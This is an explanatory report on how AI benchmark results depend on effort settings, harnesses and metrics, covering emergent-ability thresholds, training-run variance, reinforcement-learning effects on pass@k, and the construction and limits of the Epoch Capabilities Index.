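| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The same model scores from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on the settings. On the standard harness, each step above low effort raises the score, but the gains shrink from 21 points to about three. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this flattening as typical. With the adapter, effort hardly changes the score, so the adapter adds about 80 points at low effort and 36 at maximum effort.

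The maximum reasoning setting was the cheapest here on both harnesses, even though more reasoning usually makes a model more expensive to run. The model probably wasted fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one. Plotting score against effort can therefore give quite a different impression of the same runs from plotting score against cost.

Cost can still show progress when a score is close to its maximum. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort for about $17,300, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% for $4,100, which is 76% less. OpenAI had cut its token prices by only 20%, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), so most of the saving came from other changes, such as using fewer tokens. Counting tokens avoids the effect of price changes, though a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

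Published comparisons often mix settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports an ARC-AGI-3 score at high effort only, because there was too little time to test the maximum. The next standard-harness score was GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% at maximum effort, a gain of 32.5 points over Opus 5. At high effort, Astra scored 54.8%, which reduces the gain to 24.6 points. Even this isn't a fair match, because "high" doesn't mean the same amount of reasoning at both companies.

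Rankings can also depend on the effort setting. Mowshowitz notes that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis at its maximum setting but ties with its main rivals one setting lower. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it compared the model at extra-high effort with Fable 5.2 at maximum effort on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. Astra led by 5.5 points, and the nine missing tasks are 7% of the test, enough to change that lead noticeably.

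### Tools and longer reasoning as abilities

Some researchers object to treating these gains as artefacts, because a person who keeps good notes, writes a program to check an idea, or follows a line of reasoning for an hour is showing ability. OpenAI makes a similar argument about memory. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them with that feature switched on, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them under conditions few users will encounter.

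The objection is right about models that make better use of the same tools or budget, since a notebook doesn't help a model that can't write useful notes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives some support from outside puzzle games. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated about 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks by how much knowledge, reasoning and other abilities each demands, then tested 15 models on them. Models' knowledge depended mostly on their size, while logical and quantitative reasoning were stronger in models that write out long chains of reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1. Those models were also trained differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of thinking for longer.

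The objection doesn't cover a rise that testers could have had earlier by changing a setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability didn't triple on the day OpenAI switched on two features. Its earlier score had underestimated what it could do. Which comparison to use depends on what somebody wants to know:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One model on old and new questions of the same kind | Did memorised answers raise the score? |
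| Several models after the same practice | Is the newer model better apart from its preparation for the test? |
| One model on two harnesses | How much does the setup add? |
| Several models on one harness | Which model does better under those conditions? |
| Several models at equal tokens or cost | Which model gets more from a given budget? |
| Several models, each with its best general-purpose setup | What can a user get done today? |

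On ARC-AGI-3, different models lead on two of these questions. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest listed score, 100% against 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but Fable 5.2 leads by almost nine points on the standard harness. A company choosing between them for similar work would care more about the first result, since the company can use the memory features too. The second result compares how well the models do with only their own notes.

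## Jumps that remain when the metric is changed

Rescoring removes many jumps, but not all. Most of the evidence for the remaining ones comes from fairly small models, because these are practical to train repeatedly and examine throughout training.

### A threshold in pre-training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pre-training loss, which is their average error in predicting the training text, instead of by size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a saved copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of text. All the models used the same text source and basic network design.

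Models with the same loss earned about the same scores on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size. Scores on eight improved steadily as loss fell, while scores on the other four stayed near chance until loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. The four were MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. A small model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one, which helps explain why Wei and colleagues found no fixed size at which abilities appear.

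To check whether multiple-choice grading had caused the flat stretch, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, summed over all four options:

Brier score = Σ (y − p)²

Here p is the probability the model gives to an option, and y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and lower scores are better.

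The Brier score was already falling before loss reached 2.2, but it was still no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of the four options 25%. The early fall need not mean the model was learning the answers, because a model can lower its Brier score just by becoming less confident. Suppose it gives 70% to an option chosen at random and 10% to each of the others. Its average Brier score is 1.02, and switching to 25% for every option lowers that to 0.75. All three metrics became better than chance only after loss fell below 2.2, so the all-or-nothing grading of multiple-choice answers can't explain the flat stretch.

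### A late start or a jump

These results are better evidence of a late start than of a discontinuity. Du and colleagues define an emergent ability with this function, where 0 is the score from guessing:

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

L is the pre-training loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as L falls. The definition doesn't require f to jump at the threshold, and the researchers describe the measured scores as climbing gradually from there, so the change is in the curve's slope. A smooth curve that rises extremely slowly at first would look much the same.

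It is unclear what models learn at the threshold. On MMLU, they may partly be learning how to handle multiple-choice questions, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice made scores rise in much smaller models. But scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU starts later because its questions are harder. GSM8K isn't multiple choice, but Du's team didn't rescore it with a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring could account for its flat start. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to their training text and how they split it into tokens.

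### Training the same model many times

Researchers usually train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group.

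To see how this affects a trend, suppose failed training runs score 5%, successful runs score 80%, and larger models succeed more often.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | One possible series | Another possible series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 27.5% | 5% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 42.5% | 80% | 5% |
| 4 | 70% | 57.5% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 72.5% | 80% | 80% |

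The average score rises by 15 points at each step. But a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single leap of 75 points, which could come at any of the four steps. In most other cases, the score rises, falls and rises again.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real data. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually. In a second task, counting, performance rose suddenly with model size under one seed and in a nearly straight line under another. The addition task also had a real threshold. When the researchers varied the number of layers, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. Most runs failed until the models were larger still, so a single run per size could easily have put the threshold too high.

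The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the correct answer. Two groups also appeared in an MMLU experiment. The researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their last layers to random values, and trained them further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some of the smaller models scored near 0% and others scored 25% or more, while the larger models all scored around chance or better. A statistical test on the smaller models' losses rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001).

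The MMLU result is weak evidence about reasoning. Guessing would earn 25%, so models near 0% were failing to give an answer in the required form. A more interesting difference appeared in a grammar experiment, where small models learned to turn statements like "My unicorn does move" into questions like "Does my unicorn move?" Their training examples were consistent with both the real English rule and a shortcut based on word order. On new sentences where the rule and the shortcut gave different answers, most six-layer models scored 100% but some scored 0%, so models with the same design had learned different rules. The three-layer models mostly scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently.

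### What this implies for frontier models

Training a frontier model dozens of times would be too expensive, so nobody knows how much its abilities would vary from one training run to another. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, the ability is real, but the gap between the two may be partly luck, because another training run of the older model might have produced the ability too. One model's failure at a task therefore doesn't show that models of that size can't learn it.

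Luck probably matters most for abilities that a model is only just capable of learning. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, successful runs usually came to outnumber failed ones as models grew. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, also cites a comparison of training runs in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially. Models from different companies can partly substitute for repeated runs. If several of them gain the same ability within a few months, luck in one run is a poor explanation, though the companies may have adopted the same training method.

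### Following the change inside the network

Researchers have traced some jumps to particular parts of a network. An attention head is a component that lets a model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. After the sequence A B C A B, they use the first A B to predict C.

Barez and colleagues describe how Olsson and colleagues (2022) followed induction heads through training. Olsson's group measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 50th token from its loss on the 500th. This metric is continuous, but it changed abruptly while the heads were forming, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The overall loss curve had only a small bump.

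The matching timing doesn't prove that induction heads caused the change, so the researchers altered the network to make the heads easier to form. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it sooner. This is good evidence that the heads caused the change, but it doesn't show that each head changed suddenly. In a later controlled experiment, many heads developed the behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produced the abrupt change.

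A similar mismatch appears in grokking, or delayed generalization. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 7 = 3. A small network soon gets its training examples right but does little better than chance on new ones. After much more training, its accuracy on new examples rises sharply. Its loss on them also drops sharply, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create the jump.

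Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a network adds. It treats numbers as angles that wrap around a circle and combines them using trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The researchers then defined progress measures, which track how far this mechanism has developed, and calculated them for copies of the network saved earlier in training. The mechanism had grown gradually while accuracy on new examples was flat. Accuracy jumped when the mechanism took over from memorised answers, which the network then discarded.

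In this case the jump in performance is real, though the learning behind it was gradual. Nanda's group could define the progress measures only because they already understood the finished mechanism. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all evidence of internal warning signs is also retrospective. They also say the numerical findings about grokking have not been shown to apply to training large language models.

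### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

A network's overall loss can fall smoothly even if the network learns some things suddenly. Michaud and colleagues (2023) explain this with their quantization model. They assume that a network learns separate units of skill, each of which it may learn suddenly. Some skills help with a large share of text and others with very little, so learning most of them barely changes the average loss.

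Suppose the second most common skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. The network learns the skills in that order, and each one removes all the loss on the text that needs it. The loss falls to 5.8% of its original value after 10 skills, 3.0% after 20, and 1.5% after 40. It roughly halves each time the number of skills doubles, so it follows a smooth power law. The 20th skill removes only 0.15% of the original loss, but the score on a test of that skill alone would jump from 0% to 100%.

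A smooth average is therefore poor evidence that nothing jumped. By the same reasoning, an index of many benchmarks can jump sharply only if many new skills appear together, or if many tasks depend on one new skill. A new training method, such as the one behind the reasoning models of 2024, could plausibly produce either.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) describes a method, POLCA, that searches for these small jumps directly. It divides the change in loss on each example into parts that correspond to different directions of movement in the network's weights, then groups examples whose curves look alike. One group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its loss along one direction changed suddenly, while its total loss fell smoothly. In another case, movement along a single direction made the model better on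 one kind of noun phrase and worse on phrases that looked similar, and changes like these partly cancel out in an average.

These breakthroughs occur in a component of the loss, which isn't a score on any task. When the researchers grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, they found breakthroughs only very early in training. Some curves will also look sudden by chance when there are many directions and groups to search. Repeated training runs are a better check. Barez and colleagues cite a study of a million tokens across five runs, in which sudden changes in the loss on individual tokens recurred at consistent points.

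### A claimed transition in a tiny model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a jump in a model with only 3.6 million parameters. They trained it to write Shakespeare one character at a time, with five random seeds, and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is normally one pass through the training text), the average length of correct words began to rise from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply, while the loss curves showed no such change.

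The main evidence that this was a phase transition, an abrupt reorganisation like water boiling, is a statistic called the index of dispersion. Hong and Hong split the output into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. They would expect a value of 1 from random, independent events. The index for correct words started near 1 and later fell, while the index for incorrect words did the opposite. They interpret this swap as a sign that the model had begun to use words in a more orderly way.

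But the swap mostly reflects the model making fewer mistakes, and it would happen even if correct words were scattered at random. If each word is correct with probability p, the variance of the count is 21p(1 − p) and the mean is 21p, so the index for correct words is 1 − p. The index for incorrect words is p. As the share of correct words rises from 10% to 90%, the first index falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

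The continuous statistics also don't rule out a threshold effect like the one in multiple-choice grading, because by default the model wrote its most probable character at each step. Hong and Hong acknowledge that a different way of choosing characters might move the transition, and that they tested only one network design on one small text. They leave a stronger test from physics for later work: checking for hysteresis, in which a system changes state at a different point depending on the direction from which it approaches.

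### Does reasoning training add solutions?

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This might teach the model to solve new problems, or make it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

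Researchers try to separate these effects with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose the original (base) model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, and training raises this to 50%. The gap is 49 points with one attempt. With 256 attempts, the base model succeeds 92% of the time and the trained model almost always does, so the gap shrinks to about 8 points. If the base model never finds a solution, more attempts don't close the gap.

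Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for several model families in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 821 competition mathematics problems they kept out of training.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
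| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The success rate on a single attempt almost tripled, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by five points. In another comparison, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME. The version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mainly makes existing solutions more likely and often loses some of the rarer ones.

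The evidence that training adds few new solutions is stronger than the evidence that it loses existing ones. Three of the six training algorithms tested slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the 821 problems, and all six beat it by 0.2 to 1.2 points on MATH-500. These differences are tiny, though the base model's score of 96.2% on MATH-500 left little room for improvement.

A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if its answer and reasoning are both correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. That result depends on how well the verifier judges reasoning.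 Yue and colleagues had checked some hard problems by hand and usually found at least one valid solution from the base model. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Some reasoning training does not have this limit. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the success rate at every number of attempts. The student can learn solutions from its teacher that it would never have found on its own.

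### The dispute in 2026

Later experiments support part of this account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. The paper also reports that longer training can produce a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's success on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain.

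This suggests that the base model could already carry out most of the steps but often chose a bad direction. A few substitutions can have large effects, though, because everything written afterwards depends on them. The substitutions nearly doubled the average solution length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so training had made some solutions harder to find.

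Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning just makes a model's likely responses even more likely. They used a sampling method that does this to the base model without further training. On the 2024 AIME, the success rate was 9.6% with this method, 10.0% with ordinary sampling, and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. Training must have changed which responses were likely, even if it added few completely new ones.

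Rare solutions can disappear during training because they often never appear in the training attempts. Yue and colleagues used eight attempts per problem in their own training runs. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of cases, leaving no success to reinforce. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that losses are concentrated on such problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about unsolved problems and argues that a suitable curriculum (a planned sequence of training problems) can make them solvable.

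Lists of gained and lost problems are worth reading with some caution. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), standard reinforcement learning made a small mathematics model lose an average of 6.3% of problems across five benchmarks and gain 5.4%, with 256 attempts at each problem. Some of these gains and losses would occur by chance. If two identical models each solve a problem on 0.27% of attempts, each has an even chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so half the time only one of them will solve it.

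Training seems to add more solutions in some other kinds of work. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, 2026) found that the trained model's lead over its base model grew with more attempts when the models used tools to look up information. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a similar advantage in writing formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3% of problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. The trained model solved more problems with eight attempts than the starting model did with 256.

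Even a widening gap doesn't prove that a model learned a new kind of step. Zhai attributes the agents' gains to a shift toward strategies that the base model already used. Suppose a task has five steps, and training raises the success rate on each from 10% to 50%. The chance of completing the whole task rises from one in 100,000 to about 3%. With 256 attempts, the base model would almost always fail and the trained model would almost always succeed. The task would count as newly solved, and in practice it would be, even though the base model could already do every step.

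## Putting models and tests on one ability scale

A single benchmark can measure progress only between its floor and its ceiling. Researchers can get a longer trend by combining benchmarks of different difficulty, if enough models have been tested on more than one. Each model then gets one number on a common ability scale. Using one scale prevents most of the false stalls and leaps that come from changing tests. But the scale depends on an assumption about how scores rise with ability, and some claims about leaps are reliable only if that assumption is right.

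### One curve for every benchmark

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that every benchmark score follows the same kind of S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, also called discrimination. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

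Inverting the curve converts a score s into ability, because the log-odds of the score, ln(s/(1 − s)), equal α(C − D), where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. If the slope is 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so the models are three units apart. If the slope is 2, the same scores put them only 1.5 units apart.

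The slope also explains why the same improvement can look small on one test and huge on another. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, it predicts 17% and 93%.

### Joining tests through shared models

Suppose models X and Y score 50% and 88% on an old test, while models Y and Z score 27% and 73% on a new, harder one. Both tests have a slope of 1, and the old test has a difficulty of 0. That puts X at 0 and Y at 2. Y's score of 27% on the new test puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty must be 3. Z's score of 73% puts it one unit above, at 4. The scale therefore places X and Z four units apart, even though they have no test in common.

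The old test's ceiling barely distorts the estimate of Z's ability. Between abilities of 4 and 5, the old test's predicted score rises only from 98% to 99%, so that test has little effect on the estimate. The new test's predicted score rises from 73% to 88% over the same range.

One shared model isn't enough to find the new test's slope, though. If the slope were 2 instead of 1, the same scores would put the difficulty at 2.5 and Z at 3, halving Z's lead over Y. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI produced some of the scores under consistent conditions. The others came from outside sources that often used different harnesses, so differences in setup can still affect the scale.

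The fitting works like this:

1. Set every ability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
2. Use the formula to predict all 1,324 scores.
3. Adjust the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to reduce the sum of the squared prediction errors, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values.
4. Repeat until further adjustments no longer help.

The scale's zero point and unit have to be chosen, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses other units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius, so these numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

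Saturated tests remain useful on such a scale because they separate older models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index keeps GSM8K, MMLU and other old benchmarks for this reason. The difficulty of the newest tests is harder to estimate. Most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the tests look harder than they are. Later scores can correct the estimate, but because test difficulties and model abilities are fitted together, they can also shift the estimated abilities of models released earlier.

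### Whole benchmarks and single questions

The method adapts item response theory, which testers developed for human exams. It fits a separate curve to each question, showing the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability. Pew Research Center's *Appendix A* (2022) applies it to a 12-question quiz on international affairs. Seven of the questions had negative difficulties, meaning that an average respondent had a better than even chance of answering them correctly. The quiz gave the most information about people slightly below average and much less about the best informed. Pew hadn't set out to distinguish among the best informed, and it noted that very hard questions might discourage everyone else, which isn't a concern when testing models.

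In this model, the information from one question is α²p(1 − p), where α is the slope and p is the chance of a correct answer. With a slope of 1, that is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.02 when p is 98%, so it takes about 13 questions at 98% to match one at 50%.

Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark averages because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions. Using averages makes each benchmark's weight somewhat arbitrary. MMLU's average over roughly 16,000 questions counts as a single score, so splitting MMLU into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any information.

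The average score on a benchmark also may not follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. For example, a benchmark might have 50 questions at a difficulty of −4 and 50 at 4, all with a slope of 2. As a model's ability rises from −2 to 2, its score rises only from 49% to 51%, so progress would seem to stop halfway up the test before the score starts to climb again. Separate logistic curves for each question can describe this pattern, but a single curve for the whole benchmark can't.

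Epoch AI did fit individual questions for the mathematics index in its study of acceleration. Its index for WeirdML, a coding benchmark, also corrects for guessing and for questions that no model can fully solve, by converting each raw score to (raw − guessing)/(maximum − guessing) before fitting. Without such a correction, and with a slope of 1, a model that only guessed on MMLU would appear to be just 1.1 units below the test's difficulty.

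### Where the intervals come from

An ordinal scale gives only an order, as finishing positions in a race do. On an interval scale, equal differences in number mean equal differences in the thing measured. In Celsius, for example, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability, including Epoch AI's index, is an interval scale.

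His argument begins with the link function, the curve that converts ability minus difficulty into an expected score. The choice of curve determines how much ability each gain in score represents. The table compares the logistic curve with a straight line that has the same slope in the middle and stops at 0% and 100%.

| Gain in score | Ability gained, logistic curve | Ability gained, straight line |
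|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 27% to 88% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 88% to 98% | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The last ten-point gain is worth almost five times as much as the first on the logistic curve, but the same on the straight line. Ho and colleagues tried both on their data and found that they fit about equally well (R² of 0.864 for the logistic and 0.868 for the line, where 1 is a perfect fit). Predictions from either were typically off by about ten percentage points, which is too much error to tell which shape is right.

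Data can sometimes show which curve fits better. Chess ratings use nearly the same equation, with an opponent's strength in place of a test's difficulty. According to Lewis, chess moved from a curve based on the normal distribution to the logistic because weaker players were winning more often than the old curve predicted. He thinks AI scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy for a similar check.

The choice between these two curves probably matters little for the long trend, since a model near one test's ceiling usually scores mid-range on another. Lewis accepts this, and he found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' index scores and their rank order. A different curve would mostly change the gaps between neighbouring models.

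His more serious objection is to the assumption that all benchmarks' curves have the same shape. If three models come out a year apart with abilities of 1, 2 and 4, progress seems to have doubled in speed. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the abilities into 0, 1 and 2, which is steady progress. Squaring the original numbers instead makes the second year's gain four times the first. Without the assumption of a shared shape, researchers can reshape each benchmark's curve to match, and all three versions then predict exactly the same scores, so the data show only the order of the models' abilities.

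There are good reasons to doubt that the shape is shared. Chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks probably don't all have the same relationship between score and general ability. Designers also write new benchmarks to separate the models they expect to test, so the tests change along with the models. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have, on average, slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The formula allows different slopes, but the fit has to make large corrections that rely on the shared shape. A less worrying explanation, also from Lewis, is that most models in the data are near the floor of the hardest tests or the ceiling of the easiest ones, where estimated slopes tend to be low.

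### Rasch models, Mokken scaling and school tests

Psychologists have for decades had to choose between giving every question the same slope and letting slopes differ. A Rasch model gives every question the same slope, so one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every question, about 2.7 if the slope is 1. When slopes differ, the amount depends on the question's slope. An extra unit multiplies the odds by about 1.6 if the slope is 0.5 and by about 7.4 if it is 2.

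To use a Rasch model, testers must throw out questions that don't fit it. The remaining questions give them an interval scale for the odds of a correct answer, which may not be an interval scale for the skill they care about. A student who answers 90% of questions correctly has nine times the odds of one who answers 50%, but few teachers would call the first student nine times better at mathematics.

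Mokken scaling makes a much weaker assumption, that the chance of success never falls as ability rises. It can use questions with curves of many shapes, but it gives only a ranking. The index falls between the two because it lets the curves' slopes vary but assumes they all have the same basic shape. Lewis thinks this combines the weaknesses of both, because the index's unit has no fixed meaning and it still measures success at benchmarks instead of ability.

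Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement, raises a related puzzle. Suppose every question had an exact threshold, so that all models above it passed and all models below it failed. A model that passed the ten easiest questions would be better than one that passed only the nine easiest, but the results wouldn't show how far apart the thresholds were. The intervals on the scale come from inconsistent performance, so they would disappear if the questions separated models perfectly. One possible reply is that a model's success rate on a question gives more information than a single pass or fail, as long as the inconsistency reflects ability and not noise in the test.

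School testers face the index's problem when they try to measure pupils' growth over many years. Nine-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds can't usefully sit the same exam, so testers link the exams for neighbouring years, which is called vertical scaling. Lewis notes that the choice of method can determine whether pupils seem to learn faster or slower as they get older, with little evidence to show which method is right. School testers can have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils to work with, whereas the index has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

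### Reasons to read the index as roughly linear

Lewis reports that Epoch AI, in its guide to the index, describes it as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models seem, but accepts that it may not be linear in other things people care about. Several regularities support treating it as linear. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the leading models rose roughly linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year, even though the fitting procedure doesn't use release dates. Ability also rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute.

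The pace does not depend on a few tests. When the researchers repeated the fit 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks left out, the median was 0.54 units a year and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Models appeared 0.12 units better on benchmarks that leading companies had publicly reported than on those they hadn't. That is two to three months of progress, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Heavy tuning for well-known tests therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the index.

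The strongest support comes from METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that METR had measured to fit a line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 0.62. Their formula, with time in minutes, is:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

It gives task lengths of about four minutes for GPT-4, 46 minutes for o1 and three hours for GPT-5, all close to METR's estimates. One unit of ability corresponds to a 40-fold increase in task length.

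This is good evidence that the index reflects more than the quirks of its own benchmarks, but weaker evidence about its intervals. Later models do better at almost everything, so any two measures of progress will correlate to some extent. METR also fits a logistic curve, so both scales share the disputed assumption.

The formula also relates the index to the logarithm of task length, not the length itself. Lewis gives METR's 50% horizons as 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than everything before it. Measured in doublings, it was an advance of 1.3, compared with about six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Lewis finds the result in minutes absurd, and suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If so, the logarithm is closer to ability, which favours the index. But this argument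 rests on what seems reasonable about human work, and the benchmark scores can't confirm it.

Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method. The new method, described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models, which helps show whether one model is really ahead of another. But better uncertainty estimates for a model's position don't by themselves show that the distances on the scale are right.

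### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

A single ability score also hides differences between kinds of ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. The formula still predicted most scores well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

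Epoch AI tested how far the index applies to its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. A model's score is the share of those standards it meets, and 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

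In November, the next versions of both models were roughly tied at the top of the index, but they were 17 points apart on the work tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 met a much larger share of the requirements than GPT-6.2 Astra, but Epoch AI could not safely hand over any of the tasks to either model.

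The pattern was reversed in October, when GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but the two tied on the work tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The October round had only 11 tasks. If the November round was about as small, a few results could account for much of the November gap.

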